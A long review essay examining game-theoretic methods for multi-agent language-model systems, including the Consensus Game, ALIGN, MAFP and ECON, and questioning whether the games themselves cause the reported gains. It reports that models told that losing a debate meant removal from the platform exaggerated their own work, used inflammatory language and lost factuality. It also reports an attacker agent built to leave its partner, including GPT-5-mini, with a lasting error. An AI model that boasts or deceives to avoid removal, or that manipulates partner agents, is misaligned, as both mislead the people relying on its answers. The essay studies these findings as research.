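To prove that a discussion converges, researchers need a rule for how the agents change their answers. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, study two agents with such a rule. The agents are very small transformers, trained to estimate the coefficients of a linear equation from examples in their prompts. They take turns, and each one reads the other's latest estimate and moves it part of the way towards its own target:

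$$w_{t+1} = u_t - \eta S_W(u_t - w^\star), \qquad u_{t+1} = w_{t+1} - \eta S_U(w_{t+1} - u^\star).$$

Here $w$ and $u$ are the two agents' estimates, $w^\star$ and $u^\star$ are their targets, and $\eta$ is the step size. The matrices $S_W$ and $S_U$ come from the examples in each agent's prompt and determine how strongly that agent pulls in each direction.

Suppose the estimates are single numbers, the targets are 18 and 31, and the agents take turns, each starting from the other's latest estimate and moving a tenth of the way to its own target. Each full exchange removes 19% of the remaining distance to a resting point, wherever they start. At that point, the agent aiming for 18 keeps answering about 24.2 and the agent aiming for 31 about 24.8. If the steps are made smaller, both answers get closer to 24.5, halfway between the targets.

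More generally, if the agents pull with strengths $s_W$ and $s_U$ and take very small steps, the second agent's final error is

$$|u_\infty - u^\star| = \frac{s_W}{s_W+s_U}\,|u^\star-w^\star|.$$

An agent that pulls three times as hard as its partner therefore moves the result three quarters of the way from the partner's target to its own. With several coefficients, the agents can have different strengths in different directions, so one may win on some coefficients and lose on others. Cosentino and colleagues predicted the final errors from the prompts and targets alone, and their trained agents' errors were close to those predictions.

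This result is much stronger than a proof that an equilibrium exists, because it gives the point the agents converge to and the conditions under which they reach it. But that point is neither agent's target. If the correct answer is 31, the agent aiming for 31 would have done better alone. Both agents reach their target if they have the same one.

Cosentino and colleagues also construct a helper that changes its target every turn and takes its partner straight to the partner's goal. They construct an attacker that reaches its own target and leaves its partner with a lasting error. The attack also worked with GPT-5-mini, which received the data and the formula in its prompt.

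These results cover linear regression, where the midpoint between two estimates is also an estimate. If two agents answer an exam question with 18 and 31, they have no reason to average their answers. Proving a comparable theorem for GAM-Agent would require a formula for how one expert's argument changes another's response, which Zhang and colleagues don't have.

### Payoffs fitted to behaviour

GAM-Agent could state each expert's utility in its prompt, which would at least give the experts a reason to play the game. Whether they would then play it depends on how language models respond to stated payoffs.

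In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, copies of Gemini Pro play firms that decide how much to produce. One of the games has two firms, and a firm that produces $x$ units earns $x(15-X)$, where $X$ is their total production. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 5 units and earns 25. If both produced 3.75 units, each would earn 28.1, but either could then earn more by producing more while the other stayed at 3.75.

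When prompted to maximise profit in the current round only, the models moved to the Nash equilibrium. When prompted to maximise total profit over many rounds, they changed their choices very slowly. They cooperated when the prompt included an explanation of the benefits of cooperating. In a related bidding game, the prompt included advice to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. It is hard to tell how much of this cooperation came from the payoffs rather than the advice.

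To explain the cooperation, the researchers give each firm a new utility. It consists of the firm's own profit, plus $\theta$ times the other firm's profit, minus a penalty for producing different amounts. They then calculate $\theta$ from the firm's moves. In the second round, firm 1 cut its production to 4 while firm 2 stayed at 5. Without the penalty, 4 is firm 1's best choice only if

$$(15-2\times4-5)-5\theta = 0,$$

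so $\theta = 0.4$. By the fifth round both firms produced 3.75, which gives $\theta = 1$, as if each cared about the other's profit as much as its own.

However, almost any move gives some value of $\theta$. If firm 1 had raised its production to 6, the same calculation would have given −0.4, and the model would have looked spiteful. A value calculated from a single move always fits that move perfectly, so it can't be evidence that the model was maximising anything. The researchers also propose rules for how $\theta$ changes from round to round, which could be used to make real predictions. But they derived these rules from the models' reasoning and moves in the same experiments, so a good fit to those experiments doesn't test the rules.

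### Payoffs against roles

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, varied the prompts more systematically. Four copies of a model played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and each chose between an environmentally friendly action and a harmful one. In 41 of the researchers' 53 scenarios, it was an equilibrium for everyone to choose the friendly action, and in the other 12, for everyone to choose the harmful one. Depending on the condition, the agents received a persona describing their role's motives, a full table of payoffs, both or neither.

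With personas, the models almost never reached the harmful equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. Removing the personas made no real difference when the payoffs were hidden. The table shows how often the models reached an equilibrium without personas.

| Model | Friendly scenarios, payoffs hidden | Friendly scenarios, payoffs shown | Harmful scenarios, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
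| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 52.7% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.1% | 16.6% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 93.2% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 50.2% | 0% |

Llama hardly responded to the payoffs, and Mistral responded only by getting worse at reaching the friendly equilibrium. Qwen2.5-32B resembled a payoff maximiser only in the harmful scenarios, and a real one should have reached an equilibrium in the friendly scenarios too. Perhaps seeing the payoffs made it act more selfishly even though it hadn't worked out which action had the highest payoff. The payoff table covered 16 combinations of actions, which is a lot for a small model to process, so larger models might do better.

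The measure also makes failures look more common than they are, because one agent can prevent an equilibrium. If each agent independently chose its equilibrium action 64% of the time, all four would do so only 17% of the time. Even so, the same prompt change raised Qwen's success in one set of scenarios and lowered it in the other, so its behaviour depended on much more than the payoffs.

GAM-Agent also gives its experts roles, such as "expert in object recognition". These roles describe a skill rather than a motive, so they may interfere less with payoffs. But a designer who wanted the experts to follow a stated utility would still need to test them with their role prompts in place.

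### A debate with one survivor

Stated incentives can also make a debate worse. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told the agents that their discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Gemini-2.5-Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4 debated with and without this threat. In a third condition, a judge model added objective comments after each competitive round.

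| Task and measure | Plain debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals, factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays, factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

A model measured factuality by checking individual claims against search results and scoring them from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Competition had a large effect on factuality and a much smaller one on accuracy. Competitive debate with ten agents scored 0.23 on the search questions, almost the same as plain debate with four.

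The stakes clearly affected the models' behaviour. They exaggerated the quality of their own proposals and used more inflammatory language, especially on tasks without a single right answer. In the essay debates, their combined score for such behaviour rose from 0.27 to 1.18. The behaviour was aimed at winning, and it is easier to look better than a rival than to write a better essay. Zhou and Ackerman's promises of funding, by contrast, had no measurable effect on the quality of the work.

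Ma and colleagues define each agent's reward as a weighted sum of doing the task well and beating the others. The agents never receive this reward, and the experiment changes only the prompt, so it measures how models react to a description of a game. A designer who stated GAM-Agent's utilities in the prompt would rely on the same kind of reaction. The agreement term might then encourage agents to copy each other, just as the threat of removal encouraged the agents in Ma and colleagues' experiment to boast.

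The judge's comments reduced the boasting and restored some of the lost factuality, but accuracy on the search questions fell to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the guesses that such questions require. The scoring may have contributed, because it counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. An agent that listed several guesses therefore had a better chance of being marked correct than one that gave a single answer.

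## Can a game played at run time pick better answers?

Playing a game at run time sometimes improves the choice of answers, though usually by only a few percentage points. In most of these systems a program computes the equilibrium, so it doesn't matter whether language models respond to payoffs. The best-documented one, the Consensus Game, beat simpler ways of ranking the same answers on most multiple-choice tests, but on mathematics it only matched a majority vote. Games make more sense for negotiations and other decisions where people's interests differ, because the payoffs are then part of the problem.

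### The Consensus Game

A program can ask a language model to answer a question or to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. The two responses often conflict. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reconciles them with a game between a generator and a discriminator, both based on the same model.

The program starts with a fixed list of candidate answers. It picks the word "correct" or "incorrect" at random and shows it only to the generator, which chooses a candidate to match. The discriminator sees the candidate and guesses the word. Both players get 1 point if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

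Each player is a table of probabilities that the program reads from the model at the start and then adjusts by arithmetic, so the players never exchange text. For the generator, the program compares each answer's probability under a prompt for a correct answer with its probability under a prompt for an incorrect one. This normalisation lowers the weight of answers that the model tends to give regardless of the prompt.

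Each player also pays a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. When the word is $v$, the generator maximises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_G(y\mid v)\,\pi_D(v\mid y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_G,\pi_G^{(1)}\bigr).$$

Here $\pi_G(y\mid v)$ is the generator's probability of choosing answer $y$ given $v$, and $\pi_D(v\mid y)$ is the discriminator's probability of guessing $v$ given $y$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the generator has moved from its original probabilities $\pi_G^{(1)}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

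After round $t$, the program updates the generator by

$$\pi_G^{(t+1)}(y\mid v) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q^{(t)}(y\mid v) + \lambda\log \pi_G^{(1)}(y\mid v)}{1/(\eta t)+\lambda}\right\},$$

where $Q^{(t)}$ is half the discriminator's average probability of guessing $v$ on seeing $y$, over all rounds so far, and $\eta$ is a step size. The discriminator's rule is the mirror image. Jacob and colleagues set $\lambda$ and $\eta$ to 0.1 and run 5,000 rounds.

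Suppose the candidates for the cube problem are 31, which is right, and 18. The generator has a 40% chance of choosing 31 when told "correct" and a 60% chance when told "incorrect". The discriminator calls 31 correct 80% of the time and 18 correct 20% of the time. In the generator's first update for "correct", the numerator is $0.5\times0.8 + 0.1\ln 0.4 = 0.308$ for 31 and $0.5\times0.2+0.1\ln 0.6 = 0.049$ for 18. The denominator is $10 + 0.1 = 10.1$ for both.

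| | Start | After one update | After 5,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator told "correct" chooses 31 | 40% | 50.6% | about 99% |
| Discriminator calls 31 correct | 80% | 50.1% | over 99% |

After the first update, both players give every option almost the same probability, because dividing by 10.1 shrinks every difference. The divisor falls to 0.102 by the last round, so even a small lead then gives an option a probability close to 1.

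### Why the players need an anchor

Without the penalty, the players could get the maximum payoff by agreeing on wrong answers. In Jacob and colleagues' example, the generator is asked where Barack Obama was born. Suppose it outputs "Nairobi" when told to answer correctly and "Honolulu" when told to answer incorrectly, and the discriminator labels "Nairobi" correct and "Honolulu" incorrect. The labels always match the instructions, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. The payoffs don't depend on where Obama was born, so any knowledge of it has to come from the model's original probabilities.

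The anchor doesn't always remove the bad equilibrium. In the cube example with $\lambda = 0.1$, there is still an equilibrium where the generator, told "correct", chooses 31 only 0.6% of the time and the discriminator calls 31 correct only 2.8% of the time. The program reaches the right answer at this setting because of where it starts. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the bad equilibrium disappears and the two probabilities settle at 87% and 96%.

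Jacob and colleagues also cite a guarantee that each player's average probabilities stay within a KL divergence of about $1/\lambda$ of the original ones. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound is about 10, which is so loose that a player could put all its weight on an answer that started with a probability of one in 22,000.

Another way to combine the two opinions is to multiply the original probabilities. In the cube example this gives 0.32 for 31 and 0.12 for 18, so it picks the same answer as the game. With two candidates and mirrored probabilities like these, any answer the players agree on is the one with the larger product. With more candidates the two methods could differ, so we need an experiment to find out whether the game is worth using.

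### What the equilibrium added

The experiments used the original LLaMA models, which are now very old. The table gives the 13-billion-parameter version's accuracy on general exam questions (MMLU), hard school science questions (ARC-Challenge), high-school reading comprehension (RACE-High) and 200 questions about helpful, honest and harmless replies (HHH).

| Test | Raw generator | Normalised generator | Discriminator | Equilibrium |
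|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.9% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 61.4% |
| RACE-High | 47.9% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% |
| HHH | 60.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

Most of the improvement on ARC-Challenge and RACE-High came from normalising the generator, which doesn't require a game. On MMLU, neither player did well alone, and the equilibrium scored three points higher than either. Across six tests and two model sizes, the equilibrium discriminator beat the best simple ranking in ten of twelve cases, by 1.4 to 3.9 points.

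The big exception is HHH, where the equilibrium lost eight points because a weak generator influenced a better discriminator. Jacob and colleagues got 70.6% after letting the generator move further from its initial policy and keeping the discriminator closer to its own, but a designer would have to know in advance which player to trust.

The paper multiplied the two scores, but only as raw probabilities, and this barely improved on the raw generator. It did not include the product of the normalised probabilities as a control, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gain comes from solving the game and how much from combining two better-scaled scores.

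The GSM8K experiment also compared the game with a majority vote. The program sampled 20 solutions, scored each one and added up the scores for each final answer. The equilibrium discriminator got 15.1% of answers right with the smaller model and 23.0% with the larger one, compared with 14.7% and 22.5% for a majority vote. These differences are within the variation between runs.

The method is at least fast. With four candidates, a round takes about 40 microseconds, so 5,000 rounds take a fifth of a second. Open-ended questions are harder because the program must first sample candidate answers. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) points out that if none of the samples is correct, "no amount of equilibrium refinement helps".

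### Agreeing on the whole ranking

In *From Self-Check to Consensus*, Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2025) modify the Consensus Game to create a Bayesian Decoding Game. An earlier version of the paper, *Truth or Deceit?* (2024), gives the details. The players (now a generator and a verifier) get 1 point if they rank all the candidates in the same order, minus the largest gap between their probabilities. Each player responds to the other's probabilities from the previous round instead of their average over all rounds.

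This payoff doesn't stop the players from agreeing on nonsense. Zhang, Zang and Kainz prove that with $n$ candidates the basic ranking game has $n!$ equilibria, one for each possible order. With four options there are 24, and 18 of them put a wrong answer first. The penalty for differing probabilities doesn't favour the right answer either. In the printed update rule, the anchor ties each player to its own previous probabilities, so the model's original opinion matters only as a starting point.

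Once the players agree, the program labels the top half of the candidates correct and the rest incorrect. It then looks for doubtful cases near the boundary. Each candidate gets a reliability score,

$$\mathrm{Rel} = \theta\,\mathrm{DA} + (1-\theta)\,c,$$

where $c$ is its correctness score from the game and $\mathrm{DA}$ is a separate measure of how unambiguous it is. The program raises $\theta$ until a candidate from the bottom half overtakes one from the top half, and flags the candidates that changed places as "specious". This check could be useful, but it is an extra scoring rule and doesn't need a game.

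Over eight combinations of model and test, the raw generator averaged 50.6%, the normalised generator 55.3%, the Consensus Game 59.0% and the new game 60.1%. Normalisation accounts for about half of the new game's improvement over the raw generator. With the larger model on RACE-High, the new game scored 60.3%, below the Consensus Game's 62.8%. On GSM8K, it scored 15.8% and 22.7% with the two models. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote, but majority votes in Jacob and colleagues' experiments scored 14.7% and 22.5%.

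Zhang, Zang and Kainz emphasise that LLaMA-13B scored 78.1% with their game on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, while the much larger PaLM-540B scored 76.6%. The Consensus Game had already reached 76.4% on the same test. They also highlight that their game converges faster, typically within 100 rounds, compared with 3,000 for the Consensus Game in one example. This saves little time because thousands of rounds take a fraction of a second.

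### Paying judges who don't know the answer

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, object that the Consensus Game can reward a discriminator for accepting an answer it rates as wrong. They replace the discriminator with several judges based on different models, and reward them for informative agreement.

For each pair of judges, the program counts how often they give each combination of verdicts and puts the four counts in a 2 × 2 table. It makes one table for each of two separate batches of answers and multiplies their determinants. Suppose that in each batch, two judges agree that three answers are correct and the other two are incorrect. Each determinant is $3\times2-0\times0 = 6$, so each judge scores $6\times6 = 36$. If one judge called everything correct, a row of each table would be all zeros and both judges would score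 zero.

This rules out lazy agreement, but a judge who reversed every verdict would still earn 36, because both determinants would change sign. Two judges who shared a false belief would also earn money for it. Chen and colleagues keep each judge close to a starting policy that they assume is truthful, so their method also depends on an anchor.

A majority vote combines the judges' verdicts, so the natural control is a vote among the same judges without payments. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu) makes this kind of comparison for a related scheme, which asks each voter to predict the others' answers and uses the predictions in its scoring. Four models judged 871 code review items. Every version of the scheme was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, a statistically significant difference.

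The scheme did give more realistic confidence, reducing calibration error by 21% to 32%. Liu blames the lower accuracy partly on the models' shared training data, since the theory assumes voters have independent information. A payment rule that encourages judges to report what they believe can't correct a mistaken belief they all share.

### Competing for a principal's approval

In ALIGN (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), several agents compete for the approval of another model, the principal. Each agent searches for solutions and submits one answer. The principal ranks the submissions, and the agents adjust their choices over 20 rounds before the principal selects the final answer.

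An agent values an answer by how often it appeared among its own samples. Its utility is this value multiplied by a rank score, from +1 for first place to −1 for last. Suppose an agent sampled 16 solutions to the cube problem, and ten gave 18 and six gave 31. With three agents and a middle rank score of 0, its utilities are:

| Submitted answer | Own valuation | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
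|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | −0.625 |
| 31 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |

An agent should submit the answer it believes in most if it expects to come first, but the one it believes in least if it expects to come last, because a low valuation also reduces the loss.

The program chooses among an agent's candidates by applying a softmax to their accumulated utilities, as in the Hedge algorithm. But in the published algorithm, the rank of the submitted answer changes the scores of all the agent's candidates. If the agent submits 31 and comes first, 31 gains 0.375 and another candidate, 18, gains 0.625, so the agent becomes more likely to submit 18 next time. Applying the reward only to the submitted answer would avoid this, and the code may do so.

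The main theorem compares one agent with several agents that have the same total number of candidates. It concludes that some way of delegating to several agents gives the principal at least as much utility in equilibrium as any given method with one agent. It makes three assumptions:

- An agent never submits an answer if it has another that is at least as good for both itself and the principal, and better for one of them.
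- All agents generate the same number of candidates, with valuations drawn from the same distribution.
- The principal's valuations aren't negatively correlated with the agents'.

Zhu and colleagues tested two of these assumptions. The first held on 89% to 98% of problems, depending on the agent and the test, and the average correlations were between 0.16 and 0.51. The second assumption is doubtful in the main experiment because it used three different models.

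Even if all three hold, the theorem is about the principal's utility, and raising that improves accuracy only if the principal is a good judge. The theorem also compares several agents with one agent, not with a vote over the same candidates. Under a further result, the principal can get the best available candidate if agents accept a small enough loss. But with three agents, the bound allows losses of up to 1.35 on a utility scale from −1 to 1.

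ALIGN's agents approach a Nash equilibrium on average if they play for long enough. The theorem bounds how much they could still gain by changing strategy. With three agents, two candidates each and 95% confidence, one part of this bound is above 4 after 20 rounds, although no agent could gain more than 2. Reducing that part to 0.1 would take about 34,000 rounds.

### Does ALIGN beat a simple ranking?

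The agents were Mistral, Zephyr and Phi models with up to about eight billion parameters. Each used a tree search, which explores alternative solution steps and continues from promising ones. The table compares ALIGN with a vote over 16 ordinary samples and with a simplified version of an existing method called rStar, in which the principal checks and scores the agents' submissions.

| Test | Vote of 16 | Best agent before the game | rStar (simplified) | ALIGN |
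|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 13.2% | 30.4% | 33.0% | 34.8% |
| GSM8K | 62.8% | 60.2% | 57.1% | 64.3% |
| GSM-Hard | 24.1% | 23.9% | 22.8% | 24.6% |

ALIGN's large lead over the vote on MATH comes from the tree search, which the vote didn't use. Every agent already had a large lead over the vote before the game started. Playing the game raised the agents' accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points over the three tests.

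The comparison with rStar is fairer because it comes close to a simple reranking control. ALIGN led by 1.8 points on MATH and GSM-Hard and by 7.2 on GSM8K, where rStar did worse than the best single agent. When all three agents were copies of Mistral with different amounts of randomness, ALIGN scored 34.4% on MATH, against 33.0% for rStar and 33.4% for the best copy before the game.

Zhu and colleagues didn't test a majority vote over the agents' own tree-search answers. On GSM8K, a majority of three agents with these accuracies would be right at least 61% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Voting alone could therefore come close to ALIGN's 64.3%, though shared mistakes would lower its accuracy.

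Using a better model might improve answers far more than playing a game at run time. The ALIGN paper lists Qwen2.5-7B as the principal in its main experiments, although one passage lists Llama 2 instead. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B got 94.0% on GSM8K. If Qwen was the principal, ALIGN used a strong solver to rank the work of much weaker ones.

### When preferences go round in circles

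Exam questions have a right answer regardless of what people prefer. For a summary or a piece of advice, the goal may be to produce what people like best, and their collective preferences may not form a ranking. Even if each person is consistent, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and giving each answer a single score can't represent that cycle.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) handles such cases with a zero-sum game. Its method, Best-of-Nash, samples several answers and uses a preference model to estimate how often people would choose each answer over each of the others. Two imaginary players each pick an answer, and the player whose answer people prefer wins. The equilibrium is a set of probabilities for choosing among the samples, such that no sample would win more than half the time against an answer chosen this way. If A beats B, B beats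 C and C beats A, all by equal margins, each is chosen a third of the time.

The equilibrium can differ from the result of a simple reranking even when preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. Ranking by average win rate puts B first, with 70% to A's 55%. The equilibrium is A, because A beats both alternatives. The designer has to decide whether it matters more to win every comparison narrowly or to win some by a lot.

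Hosseini and colleagues prove that the answer's shortfall from equilibrium is at most $3\varepsilon C$, where $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error and $C$ measures how well the samples cover the possible answers. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better. $C$ equals one divided by the probability of the rarest possible answer. If there are four possible answers, the rarest has a probability of 10%, and the error is 0.02, the bound is 0.6, where the worst possible shortfall is 1. For free text, the rarest answer is so improbable that the bound is too large to be useful.

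In experiments on three preference datasets, the method clearly beat the untuned base model. On one of them, a summarisation task, it matched a preference-trained model. These results concern what people prefer, so they don't show that the method would choose correct answers more often.

### Decisions with several interests

In a negotiation, the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one, so a designer doesn't need to invent utilities for them. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a model to search for equilibrium strategies in cases like this.

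In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player chooses the best response to how often the other has played each move so far. In rock-paper-scissors, if your opponent has played rock twice and paper once, your best response is paper. Players who follow this rule keep changing their moves, but the proportions of rock, paper and scissors approach a third each, which is the equilibrium.

Multi-Agent Fictitious Play (MAFP) plays a game at run time with strategies written in ordinary language. Each agent represents one stakeholder and writes an initial strategy. In each round, the model summarises every stakeholder's past strategies, and each agent writes a new strategy to do as well as possible against the summarised strategies of the others. At the end, the model combines each stakeholder's strategies into one.

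A written summary isn't a true average, so the classical convergence results don't apply. Shen and colleagues leave open how fast the method converges and which equilibrium it would reach if there were several.

They tested it in 13 scenarios, including noughts and crosses, simple poker and bargaining over a sale. Qwen3.5-35B wrote and carried out the strategies for every method below. Strength is a strategy's average payoff against the other methods' strategies. Robustness is a fixed strategy's lowest payoff against an attacker that rewrote its own strategy ten times to exploit it.

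| Method | Strength | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Self-reflection | 0.477 | 0.348 |
| Debate | 0.496 | 0.363 |
| Reasoning about what others will do | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| MAFP, responding only to the latest strategy | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| MAFP | 0.533 | 0.421 |

MAFP was much harder to exploit than the alternatives, but barely stronger than prompting the model to reason about the other players. Strength may not be a very sensitive measure, since strategies written by the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.496, almost the same as a single attempt by Qwen3.5-35B.

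The controls are well chosen because they separate the effect of the game from the effect of extra rounds of thinking. Debate and self-reflection ran for the same number of rounds as MAFP and gained little or nothing over a single attempt. Responding only to the latest strategy removed most of MAFP's advantage in robustness, so the averaging seems to matter. A limit on total tokens would have been even fairer, because MAFP needs additional calls to write its summaries.

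MAFP did best in games where players have to hedge against hidden information or chance, such as poker and dice games. In bargaining over a sale, debate beat it on both measures. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, the version without averaging scored 0.899 for strength, against 0.500 for MAFP. That version quickly settled on constant betrayal, which no opponent can exploit, but if both players did this, each would end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

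## Does training agents on their utilities change the result?

Training agents on game-based rewards seems to improve their answers, but it isn't clear that the game causes the improvement. ECON and MAC-SPGG, the two best-documented systems of this kind, both beat debate in their published tests. Both train small networks that choose sampling settings, such as how random a model's output should be, and leave the language models themselves unchanged. Neither was compared with the same networks trained on a plain reward for correct answers. Rewarding agents for agreeing may even make them less accurate.

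### How ECON works

*From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces discussion between agents with training. Its system, ECON, has a coordinator and three executors, usually four copies of one language model. The coordinator reads the question and writes a strategy of about 50 tokens. For a problem about buying pizzas and tipping the driver, it suggests finding the subtotal, adding 20% and summing. Each executor then solves the problem without seeing the others' answers, and the coordinator combines the three answers. This takes about five model calls, compared with nine for three agents debating for three rounds.

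Each executor also has a belief network, a small neural network that is separate from the language model. It reads the question, the strategy and the executor's history, and produces a list of numbers $\mathbf{b}_i$ that is supposed to represent the executor's expectations about the others. From these it calculates a sampling temperature:

$$T_i = T_{\min} + (T_{\max}-T_{\min})\,\sigma(W_T\mathbf{b}_i + b_T).$$

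The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the temperature stays between its limits of 0.1 and 2. A low temperature makes the model almost always choose the most likely next token, and a high one makes its choices more random. A similar formula sets $p_i$. The main text describes $p_i$ as a repetition penalty, but the paper's list of symbols calls it top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens.

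An executor's only action in the game is to choose those two numbers. ECON looks for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, where each agent's choice is the best on average given its beliefs about what it can't observe. Here, that means no executor could expect a higher reward by changing its own two settings. An executor might still be able to give a much better answer, but answers aren't among the choices in the game. The advantage of this design is that settings, unlike written answers, can be blended, as the existence theorem requires.

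### What ECON rewards

An executor's reward has three parts:

$$r_i = \alpha_1\,\text{similarity}_i + \alpha_2\,\text{task score}_i + \alpha_3\,\text{contribution}_i.$$

In most of the published settings the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Similarity measures how close the executor's answer is to the coordinator's final answer. The coordinator gives the executor's answer a task score for whether it is correct or relevant, and a contribution score for what it adds to the other answers. The coordinator's published prompt doesn't include the known solution.

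Suppose the coordinator settles on 18 for the cube problem, where the right answer is 31. An executor that answered 18 might get 1 for similarity, 1 for the task and 0.8 for contribution, for a reward of 0.96. An executor that answered 31 might get 0.7, 0 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.38. The reward is therefore only as reliable as the coordinator's judgement. It still improves on GAM-Agent's utility, which doesn't measure correctness.

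During training, each belief network learns to predict the total reward its settings will lead to. A belief encoder merges the executors' beliefs into a summary of the group, and a mixing network combines the executors' predictions into one for the group. The aim is to find settings that are good for the group as well as for each executor. Xie and colleagues prove that the group's prediction never falls when an executor's prediction rises. But the proof assumes simple layers with non-negative weights, while the network they describe uses attention layers, which don't generally have this property.

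### What the regret bound proves

Regret is the total value that agents lose during training because they haven't yet reached equilibrium. ECON's proof limits the loss at step $t$ to a multiple of $C/\sqrt{t}$. With $N$ agents and $T$ steps, this gives

$$R(T) \le \frac{N}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C}{\sqrt t} \le \frac{2NC\sqrt T}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$, set to 0.99, controls how much future rewards count. If $C$ is 1, the sum is about 19 after 100 steps and 199 after 10,000, so the average term falls from 0.19 to 0.02. In their slides, Xie and colleagues say that this bound guarantees convergence.

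The result depends on assuming that the error in the predictions and the shortfall in the agents' choices both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. An appendix derives these rates from further assumptions, including a step size that shrinks over time and a training problem simple enough that gradual improvement always leads to the best solution. Training neural networks doesn't generally satisfy the assumption about the training problem.

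The constant $C$ is also a problem, since the appendix gives its size only up to an unknown factor. If that factor is 1 and the initial step size is the published learning rate of 0.001, the bound does not rule out even the worst possible performance until about 160 million steps. The published settings list 100 to 200 training episodes per task.

For debate, the proof assumes a gap that never shrinks, so regret grows in proportion to $T$. It models debate as a zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires random choices, and it treats the randomness as a loss. But random play at equilibrium adds no regret on average. If your opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays each move a third of the time, no strategy does better than choosing at random. Ordinary debate between language models also isn't zero-sum, and its agents don't learn from rewards. The comparison therefore doesn't show that debate is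 worse.

The bound measures loss in terms of the coordinator's rewards, not whether answers are correct, so executors could have no regret while helping the coordinator reach the wrong answer, 18.

### Is it the equilibrium or the hint?

In the detailed results from Xie and colleagues, which cover five benchmarks, ECON beat a majority vote of 64 samples by 10.9%. It beat Tree of Thoughts, in which one model explores several lines of reasoning, by 11.2%, and rStar, which they class as a multi-model method, by 6.4%. However, they report the 10.9% as ECON's average lead over single-agent methods and the 11.2% as its average lead over multi-agent methods, both across six benchmarks.

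That vote was a weak baseline. ECON beat a single answer prompted with worked examples by only 6.3%, so the examples helped more than voting over 64 samples did. A vote over answers prompted with those examples would have been a harder test.

The table gives accuracy and tokens per question for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Test | Vote of 64 | Debate, 3 rounds | ECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.4% (11,917) | 71.6% (2,155) | 81.5% (1,630) |
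| GSM8K | 89.6% (9,574) | 86.3% (1,392) | 92.7% (1,132) |
| GSM-Hard | 39.8% (16,725) | 42.0% (3,031) | 51.4% (1,519) |

Across three models, ECON used an average of 21.4% fewer tokens than debate. These counts appear to leave out training, which also requires many calls to the models. With GPT-4 on TravelPlanner, which tests planning trips under constraints such as a budget, ECON produced acceptable plans for 9.3% of the test requests, compared with 3.7% for debate.

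Xie and colleagues removed or changed several parts of ECON and tested the resulting versions on MATH to see which part produced these big improvements.

| Version of ECON | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.5% |
| No strategy from the coordinator | 71.4% |
| Detailed strategy instead of a short one | 72.3% |
| No belief encoder | 75.3% |
| Reward without the task score | 77.6% |
| Reward without the contribution score | 76.2% |
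| Reward for similarity only | 74.3% |
| Random reward | 62.7% |

Without the coordinator's strategy, ECON did no better than debate. The debating agents had no such hint, so the obvious control is to give them one. A 50-token hint that raised accuracy by ten points would be very useful, but it wouldn't require a game-theoretic model.

The belief encoder seems to help. Removing it lowered the score by 6.2 points on MATH and 8.8 on GSM-Hard. On GSM8K the reported drop was 5.6 points, but this implies the full system scored 96.7%, not the 92.7% in the main results. Without the encoder, each executor still had a belief network to choose its settings. A more informative test would remove these networks too and use fixed settings. Since there are only two numbers to choose, a designer could try a few dozen combinations on the training questions and keep the best. If that worked as well as ECON,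 the beliefs and the equilibrium would be unnecessary.

Xie and colleagues also report that accuracy improved by 14% on average after the agents reached equilibrium. The table they cite compares rewards and strategies but doesn't give accuracy before and after equilibrium. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because agents also improve through ordinary learning on the way to equilibrium.

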